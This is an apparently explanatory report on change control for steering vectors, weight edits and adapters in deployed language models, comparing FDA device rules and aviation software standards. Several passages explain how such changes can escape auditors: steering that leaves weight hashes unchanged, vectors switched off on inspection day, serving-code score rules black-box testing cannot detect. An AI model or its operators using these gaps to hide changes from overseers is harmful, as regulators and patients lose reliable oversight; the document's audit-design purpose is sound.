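# Change control and verification of internal interventions on deployed AI models

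## Steering, weight edits and what a certified version fixes

An internal intervention is a deliberate change to an AI model's weights (the stored numbers that training produced) or its activations (the temporary numbers the model computes while processing an input). Changing the prompt or the training data does not count. Developers can often intervene without ordinary retraining, including on a model that people already use.

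A regulator's or auditor's approval covers one exact configuration of a model, the certified version. An intervention produces a different configuration, which the approval does not cover. Makers of aircraft and medical devices handle such differences through change control, a procedure in which staff propose, assess, approve, test, record and release each change. A language model can go through the same procedure if everyone agrees on what counts as a change, which is less obvious for a neural network than for an infusion pump.

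This section uses one invented example throughout. A company sells a program, built on a language model, that summarizes hospital notes, and a regulator certifies it as version 1.0. Clinicians then complain that the summaries of long notes are too long and that the program uses an outdated brand name for one drug. The company adds a steering vector that shortens the summaries and makes a rank-one edit to the weights that corrects the drug name. It releases the result as version 1.1 without retraining the model or changing its prompt.

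### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Every layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network called the MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds its own output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this for layer l as

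h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the residual stream at one token, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. The final matrix in each part produces the addition, so engineers say that this matrix "writes to" the stream. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and a piece of software called the sampler picks one.

A model's weights are stored in files and stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations exist only while a request runs, and they can't be inspected afterward unless someone records them.

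### Three interventions

Activation steering changes the stream while the model runs. In its simplest form, h becomes h + αv at a chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) takes this form as its basic setting. The usual way to compute v is to run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. For a brevity vector, one group of prompts would call for brief answers and the other for long ones.

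The recipe for a steering vector leaves important details open. Ye and colleagues held the method of injection fixed on three models and varied only the text and the token positions from which they took the activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt steered successfully 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors from activations averaged over finished answers, even though those answers visibly contained the desired trait. Two engineers who both report "a brevity vector at layer 12" may therefore have installed quite different vectors, so a change record needs the vector's actual numbers.

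The steering strength, α, matters as much. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He built the vector to do this, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how often ordinary vectors behave that way. Even so, it shows that a record is inadequate if it gives the vector but omits α.

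A weight edit changes a stored matrix. The common targeted form is a rank-one edit, which changes W to W + uvᵀ, where the entry of uvᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. (Here v need not be a steering vector.) Two short lists of numbers, u and v, describe the edit completely, even though it can alter every entry of a matrix with millions of entries.

The best-known method for computing one is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng and colleagues introduced. They treat the last matrix of a middle-layer MLP as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. To change a fact, ROME first finds the key k\*. It feeds the model a set of short random texts that end with the subject of the fact, and averages the activations that reach the matrix at the subject's last token. Next it searches for a value v\* that makes the model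 predict the new fact when the matrix outputs it, with a penalty if the model's general idea of the subject drifts. The edited matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. The factor C⁻¹ keeps disturbance of the other stored keys as small as the constraint allows.

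Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 10,000 factual statements. The unedited model gave the target answer for 22.2% of them, and after ROME edits it did so for 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so producing the target answer is not the hard part of editing. In the hospital example, the subject is the drug's generic name and the new fact is its current brand name.

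An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the maker loads alongside the base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes as W + BA. W is a weight matrix in the base model and stays frozen while the maker trains two thin matrices, B and A. If W is square with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA has 65,536 and a steering vector for the same layer has 4,096. The maker can leave the base file unchanged by keeping the adapter in its own file, or change the base file by merging the adapter into W.

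The interventions also differ in how easily a maker can withdraw them. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, include reversibility among their criteria for comparing methods of adapting models. Fine-tuning is hard to undo, while methods that leave the weights alone are easy to switch off. They see this as an advantage in settings where safety matters, and it is one for an operator. But it makes an inspector's job harder, because staff could switch off a steering vector on the day of the inspection.

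### When steering and editing are the same operation

Xu and colleagues describe weight edits, LoRAs and additive steering with one formula. A layer normally computes Wh + b, where b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. After an intervention it computes (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb), where m₁ and m₂ set the strengths of the changes. Weight edits and LoRAs change W, while additive steering changes only b.

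Some steering can be reproduced exactly by editing the model's weights. Suppose the unit vector v marks the direction along which a model represents a trait, such as a habit of writing bulleted lists. To remove the trait at run time, the serving software takes the output h = Wx of a weight matrix W and subtracts its component along v. This gives h − v(vᵀh), which equals (I − vvᵀ)Wx, where I is the identity matrix. The maker could instead compute W' = (I − vvᵀ)W once, store it in place of W, and get the same output without intervening at run time.

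For example, suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), x = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0).

- **At run time:** Wx = (3, 3). The part along v is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 3).
- **In the weights:** W' has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so W'x = (0, 3).

The outputs agree, but the weight file changes only when the maker stores W'. The difference between W' and W has rows (−2, −1) and (0, 0), so it is a rank-one edit.

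Suppose an earlier component has already written (1, 0) to the residual stream before W adds its (3, 3). The total is (4, 3), and removing the direction v from it at run time gives (0, 3). If W' replaces W and there is no run-time intervention, the total is (1, 0) + (0, 3) = (1, 3). The trait survives because the edit removes v only from what W writes, and the earlier component also wrote along v.

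The remedy is to edit every matrix that writes to the stream. These are typically the token embedding, which produces the first entry in the stream, and the output matrices of attention and the MLP in each layer (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*). A claim that a weight edit only reproduces steering the regulator has already examined is therefore worth checking matrix by matrix.

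Additive steering, by contrast, adds the same αv whatever the input is, and Glass and colleagues point out that no change to W alone can reproduce this. Xu and colleagues call it a change of bias, which is compatible with that point because a maker can store the addition in the layer's bias term, or create one if the layer has none. Many current models, including the Llama family, have no bias terms in the matrices that write to the residual stream.

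A weight edit can also act as steering. Multiplying an edited matrix W + uvᵀ by an input x gives Wx + u(vᵀx), which is the old output plus a push in the fixed direction u, with a strength, vᵀx, that depends on the input. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that an edit made by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, amounted to steering along one fixed direction. Astra had built this direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, to stop a small Qwen model from looping. It applied the edit by writing a program that altered some of the Qwen model's MLP matrices, which improved the model's mathematics, and many commentators took this for a new skill of native weight editing. *Steer2Edit* (2026) does the reverse and converts steering vectors into edits of the components that write to the residual stream.

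*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a link between general weight updates and shifts of activations. The link holds only to first order and may break down when the change is large, so it doesn't show that every weight change is equivalent to steering. For small targeted changes, though, steering and editing differ more in where the maker stores the change than in what the change does. A rule based only on whether the weight file has changed would treat two versions with identical behaviour differently.

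### Steering that developers have disclosed

The best-known public case of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that its developer, Anthropic, put on its website for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had used dictionary learning to extract millions of features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) from the model's middle layer, as UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) recounts. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic held that feature at an artificially high value, which made the model work the bridge into most of its answers. For example, when asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

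Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement stresses that the demonstration involved neither a system prompt (the standing instructions a maker places before every conversation) nor fine-tuning. It names the concept and calls the model a research demonstration, but doesn't give the layer or strength of the intervention. That is reasonable for a demonstration but not enough for a change record.

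Since then, no large developer appears to have documented steering in a production model, judging by public documents up to November 2026, though they have documented it in tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being under evaluation and the effects on two kinds of test scenario. In later experiments on emotion-like vectors, Anthropic steered an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. Anthropic also offered outside developers a Beta Steering API for adjusting some of Claude's features, but the sign-up form required them to agree "Not to use the Beta Steering API in production systems or customer-facing apps".

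Most reported uses of internal tools in production involve reading activations, which is not an intervention. Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails. These small classifiers read activations and flag problems before an answer reaches the user.

In December 2024, the interpretability start-up Goodfire launched Ember, a commercial hosted service that lets customers steer a model by controlling its features directly, according to Contrary Research. The technology podcast Latent Space has featured Goodfire steering a trillion-parameter model in real time. Size is therefore no longer a barrier in principle, but ordinary tools lag behind. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two open-source steering libraries do not yet handle large models split across several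 processors. Model makers might also not bother with steering if prompting works better. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on an open model, found that a plain instruction in the system prompt still outperformed steering.

The lack of documents is weak evidence that developers don't steer production models. A developer could do so without disclosing it, and users would see nothing except somewhat different answers.

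### What the certified version has to include

The simplest way to identify the exact version of a file is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. If one bit of the file changes, so does the hash. Suppose the regulator holds the hash of the hospital summariser's version 1.0 weights. The drug-name edit alters a matrix, so version 1.1 produces a different hash and the regulator learns that something changed, though not what or how much. The steering vector doesn't change the weight file, so if the company had added only the vector, the hash would still have matched.

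Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, condenses the point into a formula, "Model ≠ Deployed System". His list of what shapes the served text includes the weights, the hidden system instructions, any retrieved documents, interventions on activations, rules that adjust token scores, and the settings of the sampler. A certified version has to fix all of these, together with the code that runs them. Suppose that the company's steering acts at layer 12 with strength 4, that it applies only to notes of more than 1,500 words, and that the edit sits at layer 17. The record would then look like this:

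| Component | What the record must fix | Version 1.1 compared with 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every weight file | One matrix at layer 17 differs |
| Steering | The vector's numbers, layer, strength, token positions, trigger condition | New: layer 12, strength 4, every token of the summary, long notes only |
| Adapters | Hash and scaling of each, and when the software loads it | None in either version |
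| System prompt | Exact text | Same |
| Sampler | Selection method, settings, any adjustment of token scores | Same |
| Serving code | Exact version, including any code that touches activations | New code that applies the vector |

A signed manifest, a list of such hashes under the maker's signature, can hold most of this.

The trigger condition is easy to forget, but it determines whether the steering is applied at all. A tester who submits only short notes to version 1.1 will never trigger the steering and will conclude, correctly for those notes, that summary length has not changed. Token positions need the same care. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a set-up that adds the vector at layer 40 at every token position during generation, while Ye and colleagues add theirs only once the model starts to write, not while it processes the prompt.

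The list of what a certified version fixes should include the system prompt, even though changing it is not an internal intervention. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates can replicate the effect of a prompt on a standard transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models use. A maker could therefore replace a paragraph of instructions with the equivalent update, which would change two entries in the record but keep the model's behaviour the same.

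Serving code can also change behaviour unintentionally. *From Behavior to Mechanism* controls for this with a run at zero steering strength. If the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, any difference between that run and the original responses must come from drift between the reference weights and the software that served the model. An auditor of the summariser would want the same run before attributing a changed summary to the vector. The code may also apply several interventions at once. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), an open-source toolkit, controls the model through a common interface called a "steering pipeline", which can combine several steering methods, so a record would have to name each one.

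A list of the components does not show how they act together. The summariser's vector enters the stream at layer 12 and the edited matrix sits at layer 17, so on long notes the edit receives steered activations and the term it adds, u(vᵀx), changes. Hewitt reports a starker case in which two vectors each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. A regulator who has examined the brevity vector and the drug-name edit only separately has therefore not examined how version 1.1 behaves with both. Either change may also have side effects on its own.

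Later training can also undo the effect of a weight edit while leaving the edit itself nearly intact. Glass and colleagues stored a brevity intervention in the weights of five models by amplifying the brevity direction. They tuned the strength for each layer because a uniform strength had produced degenerate text in preliminary tests. The average answer to prompts that already asked for brevity fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset, and three of them stayed brief. Qwen3-14B's average had fallen from 30.8 tokens to 17.1 and rose back to 26.8, while SOLAR-10.7B's had fallen from 126.5 to 72.1 and rose to 128.2. Yet across all the runs in the study, which also covered a second kind of intervention, the training undid at most 0.79% of the stored edit. Checking SOLAR's weights for the edit would therefore not have revealed that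 the model no longer behaved as intended.

How much of the record an auditor can check depends on access. With white-box access, the auditor can read the weights and activations, and compare the weights, vectors and adapters with the record. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, and Camargo gives a short proof that this cannot establish whether the outputs come from the weights alone. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. A rule in the serving code that adds 0.47 to the score of "yes" and subtracts 0.92 from the score of "no" changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%. A different model with no such rule could produce the same probabilities from its weights alone, and no number of queries would distinguish the two systems. The argument is purely formal and assumes that the auditor has no other evidence, such as a trusted copy of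 version 1.0, a log or a hardware attestation.

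## Change-control rules for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device decides before each change whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review it first. The decision depends on how the change could affect patients, so a steering vector falls under the same rule as a weight edit, even though only the edit alters a weight file. US law excludes some hospital software from its definition of a device, possibly including programs that only summarise notes. For the hospital example, we assume that the program counts as a device and that FDA is the regulator that certified version 1.0.

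### When a change needs a new submission

Most devices that need FDA's permission reach the market by one of three routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. Many moderate-risk devices go through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices of a new type, which have no predicate.

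After a 510(k) clearance, the maker must file again for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval (PMA) is broader. With some exceptions, it covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. A maker that judges a change to fall below the threshold records it in its own files and makes the change. For a 510(k) device, FDA may never learn of such a change unless it inspects the company.

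Both changes in version 1.1 of the summariser probably cross the threshold. A shorter summary might leave out an allergy, and a wrong drug name might lead to a wrong prescription, so by default the company would need a new 510(k) before release.

Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of planned changes that FDA has already authorised with the device. FDA may authorise the plan only if the device remains safe and effective without those changes, so a maker can't use a PCCP to promise a repair that the device already needs. A device on the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

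The exception helps only with changes the maker foresaw. In the hospital example, the clinicians complained after certification. Unless the company had already put shorter summaries and new brand names into an authorised plan, it would have to make a new submission for version 1.1. It could add a plan for later changes at the same time.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA finalised its guidance on writing these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current edition is dated 18 August 2025, according to FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August edition and describes the same three-part plan, limits and six example devices as the 2024 edition, which suggests that little of substance changed. The guidance's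 recommendations, marked by "should", are not binding, and a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the changes, and whether every device will get the same version or some sites will get their own.

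The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management.** The maker explains how it will collect, label, store and retain new data, and how it will keep the test set away from the developers. Test data should represent the intended patients and generally come from sites that supplied no training data. Where clinicians decide what the right answer is, the protocol describes how they do so. FDA also asks how a maker that reuses a test set will stop its developers from gradually learning what is in it.
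- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the software may change, by what method, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data. It also explains how it will limit overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere.
- **Performance evaluation.** The protocol fixes the study design, the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria in advance. The maker compares the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. It also checks specifications that it did not mean to change but that the modification might affect.
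- **Update procedures.** These cover installation, cybersecurity, labelling, messages to users and monitoring after release. One of FDA's sample questions is whether the maker has criteria or a plan for rolling devices back to an earlier version.

The third part is the impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. For each change, the maker compares the original device with a version that has only that change. The maker then discusses how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This is perhaps the most useful part of the guidance for internal interventions, because interventions that work separately can cause problems together, as Hewitt's vectors did when summed.

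A traceability table links every listed change to the methods that apply to it. FDA cites the plan by title and version number in the device's authorisation letter. The maker will generally need another submission to change the plan itself later.

### Changes that do not belong in a plan

A PCCP can't take a device outside its intended use. FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for) to be unsuitable for a PCCP, because the agency would struggle to assess them in advance. Changes too vague to test don't qualify either.

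The guidance uses six invented devices to show which changes FDA would allow under a plan and which would need a new submission. One is software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker can retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new submission to advertise that ability. Another device, a program that assesses photographs of skin lesions, can move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the planned specification, but its plan doesn't allow it to switch to thermal cameras or start advising patients directly.

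Even for a change on the list, the maker has to follow the protocol. In another example, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the agreed way of deciding the right answer) from the one in the protocol. FDA says this change needs a new submission.

Modestly shortening the summariser's summaries fits this pattern reasonably well. But if the steered model also began to suggest diagnoses, the company couldn't rely on the plan, even if clinicians found the suggestions helpful.

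### Failed tests and notices to users

If a change misses its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not making the change. The maker may retest if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) reads the final guidance as clarifying that only an "unresolvable failure" blocks a change. The distinction is sensible because a laboratory can make a mistake in a test, but it gives the maker an incentive to find an unrelated cause. An auditor should therefore ask for the results of every test run, including those the maker set aside.

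If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

Makers should tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users expect updates to alter its performance. After an update, makers should revise the labelling to describe the change, the evidence behind it and how the device now performs. They can put this information in release notes or a version history. A new version needs a new unique device identifier if the device must bear one. FDA warns makers not to describe changes they haven't yet installed, and may treat a device as misbranded if its label describes an update the device lacks.

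FDA also asks how users will see the version number when they look at the device's output. The summariser could print it on every summary. If version 1.1 later turns out to omit something important, the hospital could find the affected summaries.

### The records underneath

A PCCP removes the need for a submission to FDA, but the maker still has to generate the evidence that it would otherwise have submitted. It keeps that evidence in its quality system, the procedures and records it uses to design, make and check its devices.

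The 2024 guidance cites the older Quality System Regulation, which required makers to review, approve and document design changes. Makers had to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release. On 2 February 2026, a new rule replaced most of that text with a reference to ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. FDA describes the two sets of requirements as substantially similar when taken as a whole.

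Most device makers manage their software under IEC 62304, an international standard for the life cycle of medical device software. FDA recognises the standard, although makers can meet the legal requirements in other ways. The maker first lists the configuration items, which are the parts whose versions it controls, including components from outside suppliers. Engineers may change an item only in response to an approved change request. They then repeat any earlier work that the change has invalidated, verify the result, and keep records that link the request to its approval and to any problem report that prompted it. The maker also keeps a history of each item so that it can later trace which versions made up a release.

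IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, has no category for steering vectors. The maker decides what counts as a configuration item. Suppose the summariser's steering strength is stored in a settings file that nobody listed as a configuration item. An engineer could raise the strength from 4 to 6 without a change request, and every record would still look complete. Every component of the certified version should therefore be a configuration item, including the vector's trigger condition and the code that applies the vector.

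FDA inspectors can ask to see and copy these records. For version 1.1, they would include the change requests, impact assessment, test protocol and results, approvals, release record, and any complaints that followed. Under the rule in force since February 2026, inspectors can also see internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which makers could previously withhold from routine inspection.

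None of this requires the maker to prove by technical means that the model now answering requests matches the record. Section 515C contains no such duty, and the 2024 guidance does not call for hashing the running model or measuring its activations. The nearest requirements are indirect. The maker must keep records showing that what it released met its specifications, and it breaks the law if the label is false or if it makes a significant change without authorisation. FDA can therefore punish a mismatch it discovers, but these duties give an inspector little help in discovering one. This is a particular problem when the program runs on the maker's own servers, where staff can replace a vector in seconds.

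### Two specimen entries

The entries below show what the company might have put in a PCCP for version 1.0 if it had foreseen both changes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Steering vector for shorter summaries | Weight edit for a drug's brand name |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Summaries of notes over 1,500 words become 20–35% shorter | Summaries use the current brand name of one named drug |
| Method | Add one vector to the residual stream at every token of the summary | Add one rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, to the output matrix of an MLP |
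| Location | Layer 12 only | Layer 17 only, with every other weight unchanged |
| Strength limit | 2, 3 or 4, and no other value | Size of uvᵀ at most 1% of the size of the original matrix |
| Main acceptance tests | On 1,200 long notes from four new hospitals, summaries keep key facts at a rate no more than 1 percentage point below version 1.0, and none drops an allergy that version 1.0 reported | On 500 notes about the drug, at least 99% of summaries that give its brand name use the current one |
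| Tests for side effects | On 500 short notes, summaries match those of version 1.0 | On 1,000 notes about 100 other drugs, the new name never appears and no dose differs from version 1.0 |
| Notice to users | Release note gives the old and new median lengths and any loss of key facts | Release note gives the old and new names |
| Rollback trigger | One confirmed harmful omission, or a monthly sample that fails the key-fact test | One confirmed use of the name for another drug |
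| Rollback method | Set the strength to 0 and rerun 100 stored notes | Reload the archived matrix, check its hash and rerun the drug-name tests |

The size of a matrix here means its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a rank-one edit, this is the length of u multiplied by the length of v, so an inspector can check the limit from two short lists of numbers. Staying within the limit is only weak evidence that an edit is safe, because a small edit in the wrong direction can do more harm than a larger one elsewhere. But the limit does stop the company from using an entry about a brand name to rewrite much of a layer.

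If none of the 1,200 summaries in the allergy test drops an allergy, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/1,200, or 0.25%, at 95% confidence, assuming the notes are a random sample of those the hospitals will process. A group of hospitals that summarises 10,000 long notes a day could then see up to about 25 such omissions daily. The entry therefore needs monitoring and a rollback trigger as well as a test before release.

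Undoing the weight edit requires the archived file, because computers store weights with limited precision, and adding uvᵀ and later subtracting it can leave small rounding errors. With these errors, the model would probably behave almost identically, but its hash would no longer match that of version 1.0.

The company also has to test seven new configurations for the two entries. The vector can be off or at any of three strengths, and the edit can be present or absent, which makes eight configurations including version 1.0. If the company tested the vector and edit only together, rolling back just one of them would put an untested configuration into use.

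### Where the entries strain the guidance

The guidance covers changes to AI models broadly, but FDA acknowledges that it tailored many of the recommendations to machine learning, and one of the four protocol components covers retraining. Neither specimen entry involves ordinary retraining, but the guidance leaves some room for them. FDA asks whether each change needs retraining at all, and its examples of what a maker might modify include "only a certain set of coefficients". A rank-one edit loosely fits that description, while a steering vector fits less well because it does not change the model's own coefficients.

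FDA defines training data as the data a maker uses to build a model, including to define its weights. The prompts from which the company computes its brevity vector don't define weights, so a maker could argue that the rules for training data don't apply to them. The rules should apply, given how much Ye and colleagues' results changed with the text and token positions used to compute a vector. Choosing a strength of 4 after trying several values is also a form of tuning, so the company should keep the notes it used for that choice out of the final test.

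Lowering a vector's strength doesn't always produce a weaker version of the same effect. Hewitt's specially built vector, for example, changes task with its strength. Ordinary vectors may well behave more smoothly, but a test at strength 4 alone can't show that they do. So although a company would naturally ask for authority to use any strength up to 4, the specimen entry allows only three fixed values and requires the company to pass every test at each.

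The guidance distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which depend on factors such as the hospital or the patient. The brevity vector is global in that every hospital receives the same software, but it acts only on long notes. The plan needs to state that condition and include tests on notes above and below the 1,500-word boundary.

Acceptance criteria are harder to write for text than for most of FDA's examples. An alarm is right or wrong, so a maker can count false alarms and missed emergencies. But two good summaries of the same note can share few sentences, and clinicians may disagree about which facts are essential. The company could have several clinicians mark the key facts in each note before anyone sees a summary, then count how many of those facts the summary includes. This count wouldn't detect a summary that includes every key fact but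 misleads through its emphasis.

The drug-name entry raises the question of how specific a plan has to be. When the company applies for version 1.0, it may not know which drug will be renamed or to what. It could ask for authority to update any brand name to match an official list, using one editing method at one layer. This entry would be far more useful, but it would cover many edits, each with its own u, v and possible side effects. FDA might accept the entry if every edit had to pass the same tests before release. But FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications, so it might also find the entry too open-ended.

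### How many devices have a plan

Few figures on PCCPs have been published. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* cites a June 2026 Congressional Research Service brief, which reports that FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. The same company's *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances had an authorised PCCP by 2025. The second figure is a rough guide because IntuitionLabs, a vendor, took it from a consultancy. It covers only new clearances, not all 1,450 devices.

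A peer-reviewed research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* supports this. Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues examined AI-enabled devices and the information in their PCCPs between 2023 and 2025. Most makers were not using the plans, which the letter calls a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

One obstacle to uptake may be that a maker can't introduce a PCCP through a Special 510(k), a streamlined submission for certain changes to a maker's own device. Baumhardt notes with regret that a maker can use that route only to modify a plan it already has. Devices without a PCCP can still change. Their makers may file new submissions, or decide that a change is too small to need one and record it internally, in which case public documents would contain no trace of it.

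The definition in FDA's 2024 text covers any device function that "implements an AI model", which would include a language model, but the text doesn't mention generative models, and none of its six example devices generates text. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in devices in November 2024 and its use in mental-health devices a year later, though the committee's advice is not agency policy.

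Regulators elsewhere have taken up the idea of predetermined plans. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for PCCPs with FDA and Health Canada in 2023, and the EU AI Act has its own rule for changes that a provider determined in advance. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes global adoption as "burgeoning". Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on software that writes up consultations, a product that summarises with generative AI is likely to be a medical device. A British version of the summariser would therefore probably fall under device law, but the guidance doesn't settle how its maker should document a steering vector.

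## Change-control rules for aircraft, road vehicles and nuclear plants

Aircraft makers, car makers and nuclear operators, like the makers of medical devices, assess a change themselves before a regulator sees it. This assessment determines how much outside approval the change needs, and they keep it on file for inspectors. The main rules for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants don't mention steering vectors or targeted weight edits, so they apply to the hospital summariser only by analogy.

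### Aircraft: major and minor changes

An aviation authority approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. In the EU and the UK, Part 21 of the aviation regulations classifies later changes to that design as minor or major. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type-certificate* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect on the mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics" or anything else that affects airworthiness or the environment. All other changes are major, and a separate provision covers redesigns so extensive that they need a new certificate.

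Minor and major changes both need approval and must be "adequately identified", but the class determines who approves them. According to its guidance on changed products, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lets design organisations it has vetted classify changes and approve the minor ones themselves. Major changes generally need the agency's approval. A company without these privileges has to document each classification and send it to EASA for approval.

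Staff who classify a change have to consider disciplines other than their own. UK CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* notes that a change to engine controls may concern both engines and software. Under the same guidance, a change to the executable code of software whose failure could be serious is normally major, unless the maker only moves a parameter within a range it has already verified.

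That exception might cover a change in steering strength. If the summariser were used on an aircraft and the company had verified strengths 2, 3 and 4 separately, moving from 3 to 4 could count as a minor change, but installing a new vector could not.

### Configuration management and impact analysis under DO-178C

Most makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it in *AC 20-115D* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The maker assigns the software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident to Level E for software with no effect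 on safety.

The standard's configuration management rules require the maker to give every item an identifier, record approved sets of items as fixed baselines, and link each change to a problem report or request. The Software Configuration Index lists the exact source code, executable code and data in a release. A companion index lists the compilers and other tools, because a different compiler can turn the same source code into a different program. The installed program carries a part number that maintenance staff can check against the aircraft's approved configuration.

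When the maker modifies the software, it first reviews the safety assessment in light of the change. It then works out which parts of the program the change affects:

- Traceability analysis follows links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement or check it.
- Data-flow analysis follows values from the changed code to the places that use them.
- Control-flow analysis looks at which parts of the program run, and in what order.
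- Timing analysis checks that the program still meets its deadlines.

The maker re-verifies the whole affected area, which can be much larger than the modified code. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) gives further advice on change impact analysis, but the agency offers it as complementary information, not formal guidance.

The level determines how thoroughly the maker must test. At Level C, the tests must exercise every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at Level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. These measures would reveal little about a language model, because most of its code is matrix multiplication that runs for every token. One short prompt can therefore exercise nearly every statement, whatever the weights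 contain.

In DO-178C, a parameter data item is data that influences how software behaves without changing its executable code, and the maker manages it as a separate configuration item. A steering vector, its strength and its trigger condition all fit this description, as do the model's weights.

A maker can verify such data separately from the program only after showing that the program correctly handles every value the data may take. This is realistic for a table of engine limits but not for a vector of 4,096 numbers added to a language model's activations, so the maker would have to verify the vector and the model together.

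### EASA's AI rules and ED-324

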